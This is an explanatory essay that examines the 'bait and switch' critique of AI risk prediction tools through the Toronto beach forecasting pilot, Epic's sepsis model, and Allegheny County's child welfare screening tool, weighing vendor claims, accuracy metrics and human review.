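# The "bait and switch" critique of AI risk prediction tools

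## What the post argues and the Toronto beach case behind it

A risk prediction tool is software that estimates how likely a bad outcome is, so that someone can act on the estimate. Hospitals use such tools to spot patients developing sepsis, child welfare agencies use them to help decide which families to investigate, and in 2022 the city of Toronto used one to decide when people could safely swim. Often a person, called the "human in the loop", is meant to review the output before a decision takes effect.

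Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that sellers of AI risk prediction tools use the human reviewer as an excuse. They made the case on 17 November 2022 in *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology in 2025. The "bait and switch" is selling a tool as automation and then, once it fails, defending it as mere advice to a human.

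Narayanan is a professor who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is a doctoral candidate at the center and previously worked on AI at Facebook. They say on their *About us* page that the newsletter has over 60,000 readers.

### The argument

Kapoor and Narayanan first argue that a city department can't be expected to evaluate a predictive model thoroughly, because the failures may be subtle. A model of beach water quality might be right on most days but miss occasional extreme spikes in bacteria, or work at every beach except one. A customer without in-house experts therefore has to trust that the tool works, while one with experts would usually find it easier to build the tool than to buy it.

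Vendors sell these tools on "the promise of full automation and elimination of jobs". Buyers who believe them give the tools work far beyond their capabilities, which Kapoor and Narayanan call over-automation. When someone finds bias or a catastrophic failure, the vendors "retreat to the fine print", where they wrote that nobody should use the tool on its own. Companies also claim trade secrecy when outsiders want to examine their models. The post's two examples are Epic, which sells hospital software, and Northpointe, which makes the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending.

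Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the burden is on the seller to show that a tool is valid before anyone relies on it. Until then, they would treat any risk assessment tool as suspect, including "most tools on the market today".

The post makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. A tool may perform worse than its developer advertised even though nobody promised automation. A vendor may promise too much about a tool whose users catch its mistakes. Whether anyone uses the human reviewer to avoid blame is also a separate question from whether the reviewer helps. The post supports its claims with four cases: the Toronto beaches, Epic's sepsis model, a Dutch algorithm for detecting benefits fraud, and a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

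The post's first example is Toronto, and Narayanan had already made the same charge about it, in nearly the same words, in The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022). He added there that human oversight would cancel the savings buyers hoped for. That article is also the best source for what happened at the beaches.

### Toronto's pilot

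Toronto's aging sewers collect household waste and stormwater together, and heavy rain can push untreated sewage into Lake Ontario. The city samples the water at its beaches every day in summer, and a laboratory counts the E. coli, a bacterium whose presence points to other harmful organisms. The city posts a beach as unsafe when the count exceeds 100 E. coli per 100 milliliters, a stricter limit than the province's 200, according to the City of Toronto. The count takes up to 24 hours, so the flag on Tuesday is based on water sampled on Monday.

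The lag does little harm at most of the city's beaches, because bacteria levels there change slowly. But rivers carry bacteria to Sunnyside and Marie Curtis Park East, and Toronto Public Health told Global News that water quality at those two beaches "fluctuates rapidly unlike the other eight Toronto beaches" (*Heading to the beach this summer?*, 2026).

For these two beaches, the department hired Cann Forecast, a Montreal startup that grew out of a 2016 hackathon. The CA$30,000 contract covered a one-year pilot in the 2022 season. Officials took no competing bids because they believed the company "was the only known vendor" of such models. Cann Forecast advertised on its website that its advisories were "90% accurate on average".

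The model combined historical data with measures such as rainfall, temperature and wind direction, and it went live on June 3. The city kept sampling the water daily, but the forecasts superseded the laboratory results even when those showed high E. coli, as the Toronto Star reported in *Safe for swimming?* (2022). The department reasoned that the water may have improved since the previous day's sample. This is a fair point if the model predicts current water quality more accurately than a day-old test.

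Isabel Fleisher, who works for the water advocacy group Swim Drink Fish and swims near Sunnyside, began to doubt the city's forecasts within a couple of weeks. The city was listing the beach as safe on days when its own laboratory found high E. coli, sometimes right after a rainstorm. Fleisher started a spreadsheet comparing the forecasts with the test results, and had counted 30 wrong forecasts by the time the Toronto Star published its story on August 10. Marie Curtis beach had once been open with nearly four and a half times the permitted level of E. coli. The department told the paper that the model was still "a significant improvement" on traditional testing.

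### What the Sunnyside numbers show

After the season, The Information compared the forecasts with the city's laboratory data and found that, across both beaches, the model had classified the water as safe 46 times when E. coli exceeded the limit. The most complete figures, which Toronto Public Health confirmed, are for Sunnyside, where the water was unsafe on 50 of 94 days.

| Method at Sunnyside, 2022 | Unsafe days caught | Unsafe days missed | Sensitivity |
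| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cann Forecast's model | 19 | 31 | 38% |
| Previous day's laboratory test | 27 | 23 | 54% |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases, here unsafe days, that a tool flags, while accuracy is the share of all days that it classifies correctly. At a beach that is unsafe one day in ten, a permanent "safe" sign would be 90% accurate but have a sensitivity of zero. A buyer can therefore learn very little from an advertised average accuracy of 90% without knowing the mix of beaches it covers. Sunnyside, for example, was unsafe more than half the time.

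The model fell far short even on overall accuracy. It missed 31 unsafe days, so it could have been right on at most 63 of the 94 days (67%), and only if it never closed the beach needlessly. The Information called it "less accurate than a coin flip", which is true for unsafe days, since a coin flip would have flagged about half of them. But a coin flip would also have closed the beach on about half of the safe days, and the report gives no count of the model's false alarms.

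The missing count also matters for the comparison with the old method. Suppose the old method carried yesterday's result over to today. Each run of unsafe days would then begin with a miss and end with a false alarm, so 23 misses imply roughly 23 false alarms. The old method would have been right only about half the time, and the model would have beaten it overall by raising fewer than about 15 false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan's statement that the tool was less accurate than daily testing is therefore well supported for unsafe days but unproven for overall accuracy. Unsafe days should probably count for more in public health, because a false alarm only keeps somebody from swimming, while at the city's limit about 32 in 1,000 bathers risk a stomach illness.

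Disputes over these tools often involve two other measures. Positive predictive value is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct. For Sunnyside, it would be the share of the model's "unsafe" days on which the water really was unsafe. Calculating it requires the same missing count of false alarms. AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random real case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the score chosen to trigger an alert, so a tool with a respectable AUC can still miss most real cases if its owner sets that threshold too high.

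### How well Toronto fits the charge

When The Information presented its findings to the city, a spokesperson said that "decisions to post or not to post a beach as safe" were made by staff, who reviewed each forecast and considered any anomalies. The spokesperson did not respond when asked whether staff had ever overridden the model. In the city's own data, the posted flags at the two beaches never differed from the model's predictions. Perhaps staff reviewed every forecast and agreed each time. If so, they agreed with all 46 of the dangerous errors, and their review did not make swimmers any safer.

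The Toronto case is strong evidence about the model's accuracy and how little the human in the loop did, but weaker evidence about the conduct of vendors, the subject of the post's title. The customer was the one that pointed to human review. Cann Forecast, the vendor, declined to comment and referred questions to the health department, and the press coverage contains no fine print from the company about using the model alone. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the defense to "officials", but then call it a familiar pattern and describe what AI vendors do.

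The bait in Toronto also differed from the one the post describes. Cann Forecast's quoted claim was about accuracy, and the city said it bought the tool to get a more reliable answer than a day-old test could give. Nobody in the coverage promised to eliminate jobs, and daily sampling continued all summer. Toronto is instead an example of over-automation by a buyer that believed an accuracy figure.

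Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that officials "never checked the performance of the deployed model over the summer" is too strong. Fleisher told The Information about a mid-July meeting with Mahesh Patel, the manager in charge of the pilot, who said that the department knew of problems with the predictions. According to Fleisher, Patel conceded that it was wrong to have an E. coli level of 400 "and say it was safe". Patel did not respond to the reporters. On August 15, five days after the Star's story, officials discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside. They fixed the problem, but too late to change the overall results.

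So officials did look at some point, though there is no sign of a systematic check before the season ended. This account is arguably less flattering to the city than the post's, since the department was still publicly calling the model a significant improvement weeks after the July meeting. The 38% figure also describes the system as Toronto ran it, with bad weather data. The model might have done better with correct data, but how much better is unknown because the city did not say when the fault began.

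The Toronto case also complicates the first step of the argument, that buyers can't evaluate what they buy. Laboratory results showed the correct answer a day later, and an advocate used a spreadsheet to find the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in part, calling it an "elementary" failure of evaluation and warning that others are subtler. In *Predictive Models 101*, an explainer for Swim Drink Fish, Isabelle Oke cites Health Canada's guidance that operators should keep comparing forecasts with actual bacteria levels. The same guidance favors sites where those levels are neither too steady nor too erratic, so Toronto may have picked the two beaches where a forecast was most needed and hardest to make.

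Other health authorities have kept using such models. The health unit for Windsor and Essex County, also in Ontario, ran one in 2025 and checked it statistically, according to its *Beach Water Forecast Program 2025 Summary Information Report* (2026). Swim Drink Fish told the Star that it objected to using a pilot model as the only source, not to modeling in general.

### After the pilot

Toronto went back to laboratory tests at all its beaches in 2023. The city later wrote that it was still improving the model and aimed to have it running in the summer of 2025. No public record shows that this happened. Swim Guide (2025), a listing service that uses the city's data, based Marie Curtis's status that September on daily samples and said that advisories depended on E. coli counts. A Toronto Public Health (2025) report on AI covers three pilot projects, none of them at a beach, though one is a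 proposal to predict food safety infractions at restaurants and other premises. The City of Toronto's *Beach Water Quality* page, as updated in June 2026, explains the daily sampling and the delay in laboratory results, then advises swimmers to judge the rain and wind for themselves. The city also sampled daily in 2022, so daily sampling doesn't rule out a model, but it would be odd to run one and not mention it in that advice.

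### Responses to the post

The post drew approving attention, and apparently no vendor, developer or official published a rebuttal. Two weeks after the post appeared, Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2022) quoted its conclusion about the burden of proof. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, includes the post as one of three reports on the Toronto case, titled *False Negatives for Water Quality-Associated Beach Closures*. The entry names Toronto Public Health as the alleged developer of the system and leaves out Cann Forecast, so anyone using the database to see which vendors' tools fail would miss this one.

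The more substantive replies came from readers commenting on AI as Normal Technology. One, who had published on the problem in digital health, attributed much of the over-optimism about machine learning to the academic literature. If that is right, a vendor can overstate a tool's performance in good faith by repeating the kind of result that researchers publish, and the remedy has to address published research as well as sales claims. Another reader suspected that the bait and switch works as a legal "out". In that reader's view, when a monitored tool causes harm, either the software or the person monitoring it is at fault, and a court will eventually have to decide which. The reader also wanted governments to be entitled to refunds for technology bought on false claims.

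## The authors' case that vendors promise more than their tools deliver

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their post while working on a longer paper with Angelina Wang, also of Princeton, and Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research. The post warns buyers about particular tools, while *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes a whole category. It argues that people should presume any tool in that category illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, though it applies a less strict standard to low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees a travel advertisement.

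The category is predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on that prediction. Software that applies a welfare agency's written rules falls outside it because the software doesn't learn from data. Toronto's model also falls outside it because the city was making decisions about beaches rather than people. Of the post's four cases, only the Allegheny County tool is among the paper's main examples, though the paper also cites Epic's sepsis model and the Dutch benefits algorithm as past failures.

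### Seven flaws

The four researchers went through 387 news reports, academic papers, data-science contests and other documents, and found 47 likely applications. They then picked eight for close study, based on how much the decision matters in someone's life and how widely institutions use the tool. They argue that the same seven flaws affect all eight:

- Good predictions can lead to bad decisions. A court that sets a higher bail because a defendant looks risky may make reoffending more likely.
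- Developers predict what they can measure instead of what matters. Optum's ImpactPro, which helps select patients for extra care, predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs.
- The training data rarely match the place of use. Some jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data, so courts there detain too many people.
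- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and no adjustment to the algorithm can equalize every kind of error when the groups' underlying rates differ.
- People can't effectively contest the decisions, often because they can't see the data or the model.
- People adapt their behavior to the tool. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer helps them.

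Wang and colleagues argue that fixing these flaws removes what made the tool attractive to buyers, even if any one of them might look like an engineering problem. For example, a developer needs an experiment to learn whether a lending decision was good, and may wait years to see who defaults. An institution that lets people contest decisions has to explain them, open up its data and pay staff to hear appeals. Buyers like predictive optimization because it seems to avoid all this work and run on data they already have.

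The case studies are weaker support than the general argument about how developers build these models. Wang and colleagues rate eight tools on seven flaws and report at least some evidence for all 56 combinations, but 34 of those ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They attribute this to secretive companies and a lack of outside research, which is plausible, but a company's secrecy doesn't show that its tool fails. They also chose the tools for their consequences, from a search that relied on news stories about algorithms, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often ordinary tools fail. The post's suspicion of "most tools on the market today" therefore has to rest on the general argument.

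### What the vendors promised

Companies sell six of the eight tools. The other two, Allegheny County's and a Facebook system for spotting users at risk of suicide, belong to the institutions that use them. Wang and colleagues collected the sellers' claims, and the promises about accuracy were quite different from those about labor.

| Tool and purpose | Claim about accuracy | Claim about labor |
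| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstart, loans | "significantly more accurate than traditional lending models" | 73% of loans fully automated |
| Velogica, life insurance | "validated risk assessment effectiveness" | Human underwriting on less than 5% of applications |
| HireVue, hiring | Assessments "actually predict job success" | "Fast", with no figure |
| COMPAS, criminal justice | "moderate to good" at telling reoffenders from others | Efficient for overloaded courts |
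| EAB Navigate, college dropout | "otherwise unobtainable insight" into students | Helps advisers reach more students |
| Optum ImpactPro, patient care | Identifies who needs special programs | Helps staff prioritize |

Only Upstart and Velogica give a figure for automation. Wang and colleagues cite a higher figure for Upstart on their project website, over 75% of loan decisions. Both companies plainly promise that a machine will make decisions, which fits the "bait" in the post well. But Wang and colleagues quote no later statement in which either company fell back on human review, so they don't show the "switch" for these two.

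HireVue is a less clear case. In a promotional video that WBUR (2024) broadcast, its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that AI would "reduce human bias" and that every candidate would now get an interview. No employer with hundreds of applicants could interview them all using only human interviewers, so the offer depends on automation even though the pitch is about fairness. Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the newsletter post that announced the paper, says companies claim that predictive optimization "does away with human discretion entirely". That goes further than most of the claims collected for the paper. EAB, for instance, told colleges that their advisers could use its model "with confidence", which assumes that colleges would still employ advisers.

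Nearly all vendors promised accuracy, but their claims were often hard to check. Velogica's owner, the reinsurer SCOR, has published no accuracy figures. HireVue's assessments had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81 in one published study, whose authors called anything above 0.60 fairly good. HireVue also released an audit in 2020, but readers had to agree not to copy or excerpt it, so Wang and colleagues do not count it as public. The evidence is stronger for the post's broader complaint, that vendors ask buyers to trust their tools' performance without proof, than for the claim that vendors routinely promise to replace staff.

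### Whether human review uses up the savings

Where vendors do promise to save labor, the authors object that a review thorough enough to catch the tool's errors takes up the time the buyer hoped to save.

In an example with invented numbers, an agency decides 10,000 applications a year and spends 30 minutes on each, or 5,000 hours in total. It then buys a tool that scores every application. If a reviewer spends 3 minutes approving each score, the review takes 500 hours and the agency saves 90% of its labor. But nobody can read a file in 3 minutes, so the reviewer will catch few errors. Reading the file and forming an independent view might take 25 minutes, or about 4,170 hours over the year. That reduces the saving to 17%, not counting the price of the software or the time spent on appeals.

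The agency's only alternative is to review a subset of the files. Reading the 1,000 most doubtful applications in full would also take 500 hours. This works if the scores reliably separate doubtful cases from clear ones, but no one will review an application that the tool gets wrong with high confidence. Velogica's figure of less than 5% suggests a similar arrangement. Appeals could catch some of the remaining errors, though Wang and colleagues note that life insurers found appeals harder to resolve after automating, because there was no human who had made the original decision and could explain it.

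The objection fails when the buyer wants better targeting and never planned to cut staff. Suppose the same agency has enough auditors to examine 1,000 files a year. They find 50 serious mistakes when they pick files at random and 150 when they pick the files with the highest scores. The auditors work the same hours as before, and the agency pays them for their careful reading. The tool was wrong about 850 of the 1,000 files but still tripled the number of mistakes found. EAB, Optum and Epic, the company with the best-documented case, mostly offer this kind of help.

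### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. In the late 2010s, Epic released a model that gives every patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's software, and hundreds of hospitals turned the model on. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

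In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight of them to find one case. The post's statement that 88% of the alerts were false comes from this result.

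Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted as a prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's next score. The hospital later bills for sepsis, and an evaluation that counts the high score as a success gives the model credit for sepsis the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

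Kapoor and Narayanan call this data leakage, an error in which a developer builds or tests a model with information that it would not have in real use. An alert is useful before anyone suspects sepsis, when there is no antibiotic order for the model to use. They overstate the point in *AI as Normal Technology* when they write that a patient on antibiotics has already been diagnosed with sepsis, since doctors send many people with ordinary infections home with antibiotics. But a later study supports the general worry. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected that the model's inputs encoded clinicians' own suspicions and that the model got no more out of the patient data than the clinicians did.

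Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, was less critical of Epic than the post was. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define the onset of sepsis. On that account, Epic's number was correct but measured something hospitals had little reason to care about. A buyer reading the information sheet would still have expected a much better tool than the one they got.

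Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. But changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed, a trade-off Epic acknowledged in the same statement.

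Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". These were septic patients in the Michigan data whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. This is a better reply than the one about thresholds, because these are the patients an alert could help. But the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, so staff would have had to check about 38 of them for each such patient. Some hospitals might accept that workload for a deadly condition, while at others nurses would soon ignore the alerts.

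Kapoor and Narayanan treat Epic's reply in a separate statement, *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, as the switch. Epic wrote that "robust clinical workflows" around its tools "give the tools purpose and allow for improved outcomes". They present this in their post as an attempt to deflect criticism. It would be a switch if Epic had first sold the model as a replacement for clinical judgment, but neither the post nor the paper quotes such a promise, and the model's output is an alert, which makes little sense without a nurse or doctor to receive it. Epic did oversell the model's accuracy, which is a separate and serious charge.

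A randomized trial also supports the point about workflow. In 2019, researchers at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients either to standard care or to care in which Epic's warning also went to a pharmacist. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* reports that patients in the warning group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that the antibiotics came almost an hour sooner. She credited "people, process and technology working in concert" and stressed that MetroHealth had used no extra resources. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for much of the benefit. Even so, it suggests that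 a mediocre model can be of some use if a hospital organizes people around it.

### The second version

In November 2022 Epic released an overhauled version of the model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, and Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version's performance varied across nine hospitals, which was a good reason to train the model locally.

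The best evidence on the new version comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and ran both versions on the same patients. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, had worked on the critical 2021 study.

| Study and version | AUC per hospital stay | Sensitivity (septic patients flagged) | Positive predictive value (flagged patients with sepsis) |
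| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan, version 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, version 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, version 2, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. This time Epic's own AUC figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with what outsiders found. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than it was. False alarms are still common because sepsis is rare. At least 74% of the flagged patients did not have it. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site.

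I think this partly supports both sides. Epic fixed much of what its critics had complained about, which someone who shared Wang and colleagues' pessimism would not have expected. But all four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the improvement came with local work that a plug-and-play product was supposed to make unnecessary.

Many hospitals kept using Epic's original sepsis model after the company, in the post's words, "stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis prediction model." In August 2025, almost three years after the overhaul, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organizations were still on version 1, compared with 95 on version 2. The one-size-fits-all approach also partly continued in an untuned "global" edition of version 2, which Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston, tested in 2024.

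In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored a new sepsis model on the same 31,951 hospitalizations in two ways. The usual way keeps one score per hospital stay. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but the method overstates the model's accuracy, partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. When the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

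Tuning may explain part of the drop. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area system, and found that the AUC fell only from 0.89 per stay to 0.84 per prediction. The Tufts team also averaged separate AUCs for each hour of the stay, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a hospital that sees an AUC of 0.86 on an information sheet should ask whether the vendor calculated it per stay or per prediction.

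### The book and its critics

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) brought the argument to a wider audience, and its chapter on the failures of predictive AI has a section called "Overautomation". The book repeats the charge that vendors sell these tools as cheap because they need no human oversight, yet often "include fine print saying that they should always be used with human supervision". A review in The New Republic, *AI Scams Are the Point*, quotes this line and adds that developers know the supervision will not happen, but the cases of Upstart, Velogica and Epic do not establish this claim about intent.

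The book also makes a bolder claim about accuracy than the post does. In a passage quoted in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, it says predictive AI "will likely never work" because human behavior is inherently hard to predict. Epic's model is poor evidence for or against this claim because sepsis is a biological process. Wang and colleagues say that such processes are more predictable than social ones, yet they list Epic's failure under the limits of social prediction.

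In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht objects to the standard of comparison. He argues that human judgment is inconsistent and biased too, so a tool should be judged by whether it improves on the system it replaces, and he thinks it usually does. An AUC of 0.63 can't show whether it does by itself, but a trial like MetroHealth's, which compares care with and without the alert, comes much closer.

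The New Republic's reviewer credits Narayanan and Kapoor's book with deflating hype but objects on political grounds that it neglects who controls AI and to what ends. Narayanan and Kapoor trace much of the demand for bad tools to failing institutions. The reviewer replies that police departments, border authorities and armies may be working as intended, and will want tools for surveillance and control whether or not the predictions are any good. Honest marketing wouldn't stop such buyers, and a more accurate tool could make them more dangerous. Wang and colleagues' paper offers a partial answer. They left out structural objections on purpose, reasoning that an official choosing a tool can dismiss a call to overhaul criminal justice as somebody else's job, but can less easily dismiss evidence that the tool doesn't do what its seller promised.

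## The developers' case that a risk score helps people decide better

The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool argue, much as Inzlicht does, that critics should compare a tool with the people who would otherwise decide alone. They also say they always meant the score to inform a person's decision. If that is true, there was no switch, because pointing to the human reviewer just describes the product.

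Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology, led the team that built the tool for Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, now a professor of social work at the University of North Carolina, was also on the team. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes how the county's hotline worked before the tool went live in August 2016. When somebody reports a family, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or close the referral ("screening out"). The county already had linked records on the people involved, from jail stays to mental health services, but reading them all could take hours, and screeners used them inconsistently. From 2010 to 2016 they screened out 52% of reports, and 53% of the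 children in those reports were reported again within two years.

The developers wanted a score that would summarize these records. They wrote that nobody "intended or suggested" that the algorithm would replace human decisions, and they ruled out full automation because the model does not use the allegation itself. A family with no history can get a low score even if the caller has described an emergency.

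### How the tool works

State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the score matters only for the other referrals, which mostly concern neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the steps. The screener reads the allegation and then runs the tool. For each child in the household, a model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The model uses records of earlier referrals, court cases, jail stays and other contact with county services, but not race. The tool converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest one in the household. Investigators who later visit the family don't see the score.

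If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. Investigation is then the default, and a supervisor has to approve screening the referral out. In 2018 the county added a low-risk protocol that recommends screening the referral out, but staff can ignore it without approval.

The county originally called the high-risk category "mandatory screen-in", which raises the question of whether a default is still only advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) has the best figures. Before the tool, screeners investigated 58% of the referrals that would have met the mandatory threshold; afterward, they investigated 71%. When the label actually appeared on the screen, they investigated 66%, so they overrode it about a third of the time.

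People disregard the default instruction too often for it to count as an automated decision. But it makes disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing, and only when the tool recommends an investigation. Rittenhouse and her co-authors think the default produced much of the tool's effect, which would mean that the tool did more than supply information.

### The leakage charge

The AI as Normal Technology post makes two charges about the tool itself: data leakage led to exaggerated claims about its performance, and the tool was biased against Black families. The first charge probably comes from the 2018 paper, in which the developers reported two mistakes of their own.

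The developers set aside a random 30% of the records to test the model. The county keeps a separate record for each child on a referral, so one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data. Courts that remove one child often remove the siblings too, which made the test too easy. The developers also picked the model's 71 input variables using all the data, including the test records. When they corrected both mistakes, a copy of the model had an AUC of 0.74. Flagging the top quarter of scores would have caught 54% of the children whom courts later removed. Even the corrected test covered only children whom the county had investigated, because nobody can know what a court would have decided about the rest.

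So the charge is accurate, though the post leaves out that the developers found and published the errors themselves. They said that finding them earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool. That may be true, but the county relied on an inflated figure when it started using the tool. Other technical choices also lacked rigor. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* quotes a footnote in which the developers called their threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary".

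### The dispute over race

*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) brought wide attention to the charge of bias by reporting research from Carnegie Mellon University. Among children reported for neglect between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores would have marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for "mandatory" investigation. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, didn't dispute the numbers but called the research a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used the tool.

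It was hypothetical in one important respect. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, had estimated what would happen if the county followed the scores with no human involved. The county objected that their data were out of date and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran the analysis and got these results:

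| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have widened the gap considerably, but screeners who used it did not. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In the new data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, a larger share than screeners investigated in either group, so some of the extra gap may come from investigating more families in total.

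A gap in scores doesn't by itself prove bias, since the children may face different risks. But the model learns about risk from public records and past removals, and poor families have more contact with the agencies that keep those records. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that for this reason the families his office sees will get higher scores than white middle-class families.

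The table is weak evidence for the developers' hope that the tool would reduce bias, because the gap narrowed by only 0.7 points after the county began using it. The county also gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the developers found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity".

The rerun also undermined a finding from the first analysis that would have helped the developers, that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it. That finding fit decades of research in which statistical models usually predict better than experts, but with the new data the tool was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They also doubted that the comparison was fair, because it judged screeners by how well they predicted removals, which the screeners don't see as their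 job.

### The 2026 study of Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They studied 79,725 referrals, mostly for neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the county used the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward, and by 6 points among referrals with scores of 18 or more, where the default usually applies. The gap in home removals within three months of a referral fell by 1.7 points, or 48%.

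The researchers also looked for mistakes, because closing a gap isn't necessarily good for children. They counted a case as missed if the county screened out a referral and then placed a child from that referral in foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by about 3 per 1,000 referrals for both Black and white children. Unnecessary investigations, meaning those that confirmed no allegation, fell by 18% in both groups.

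The gap seems to have narrowed partly because the county investigated more white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of the highest-risk referrals rose for both races, slightly more for white children. People who think the county misses too many children in danger will welcome this, but those who think investigations themselves harm families may not.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the three researchers who wrote the 2026 study, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, along with interests in a data analytics consulting company. These ties are a reason to look closely at the study's design.

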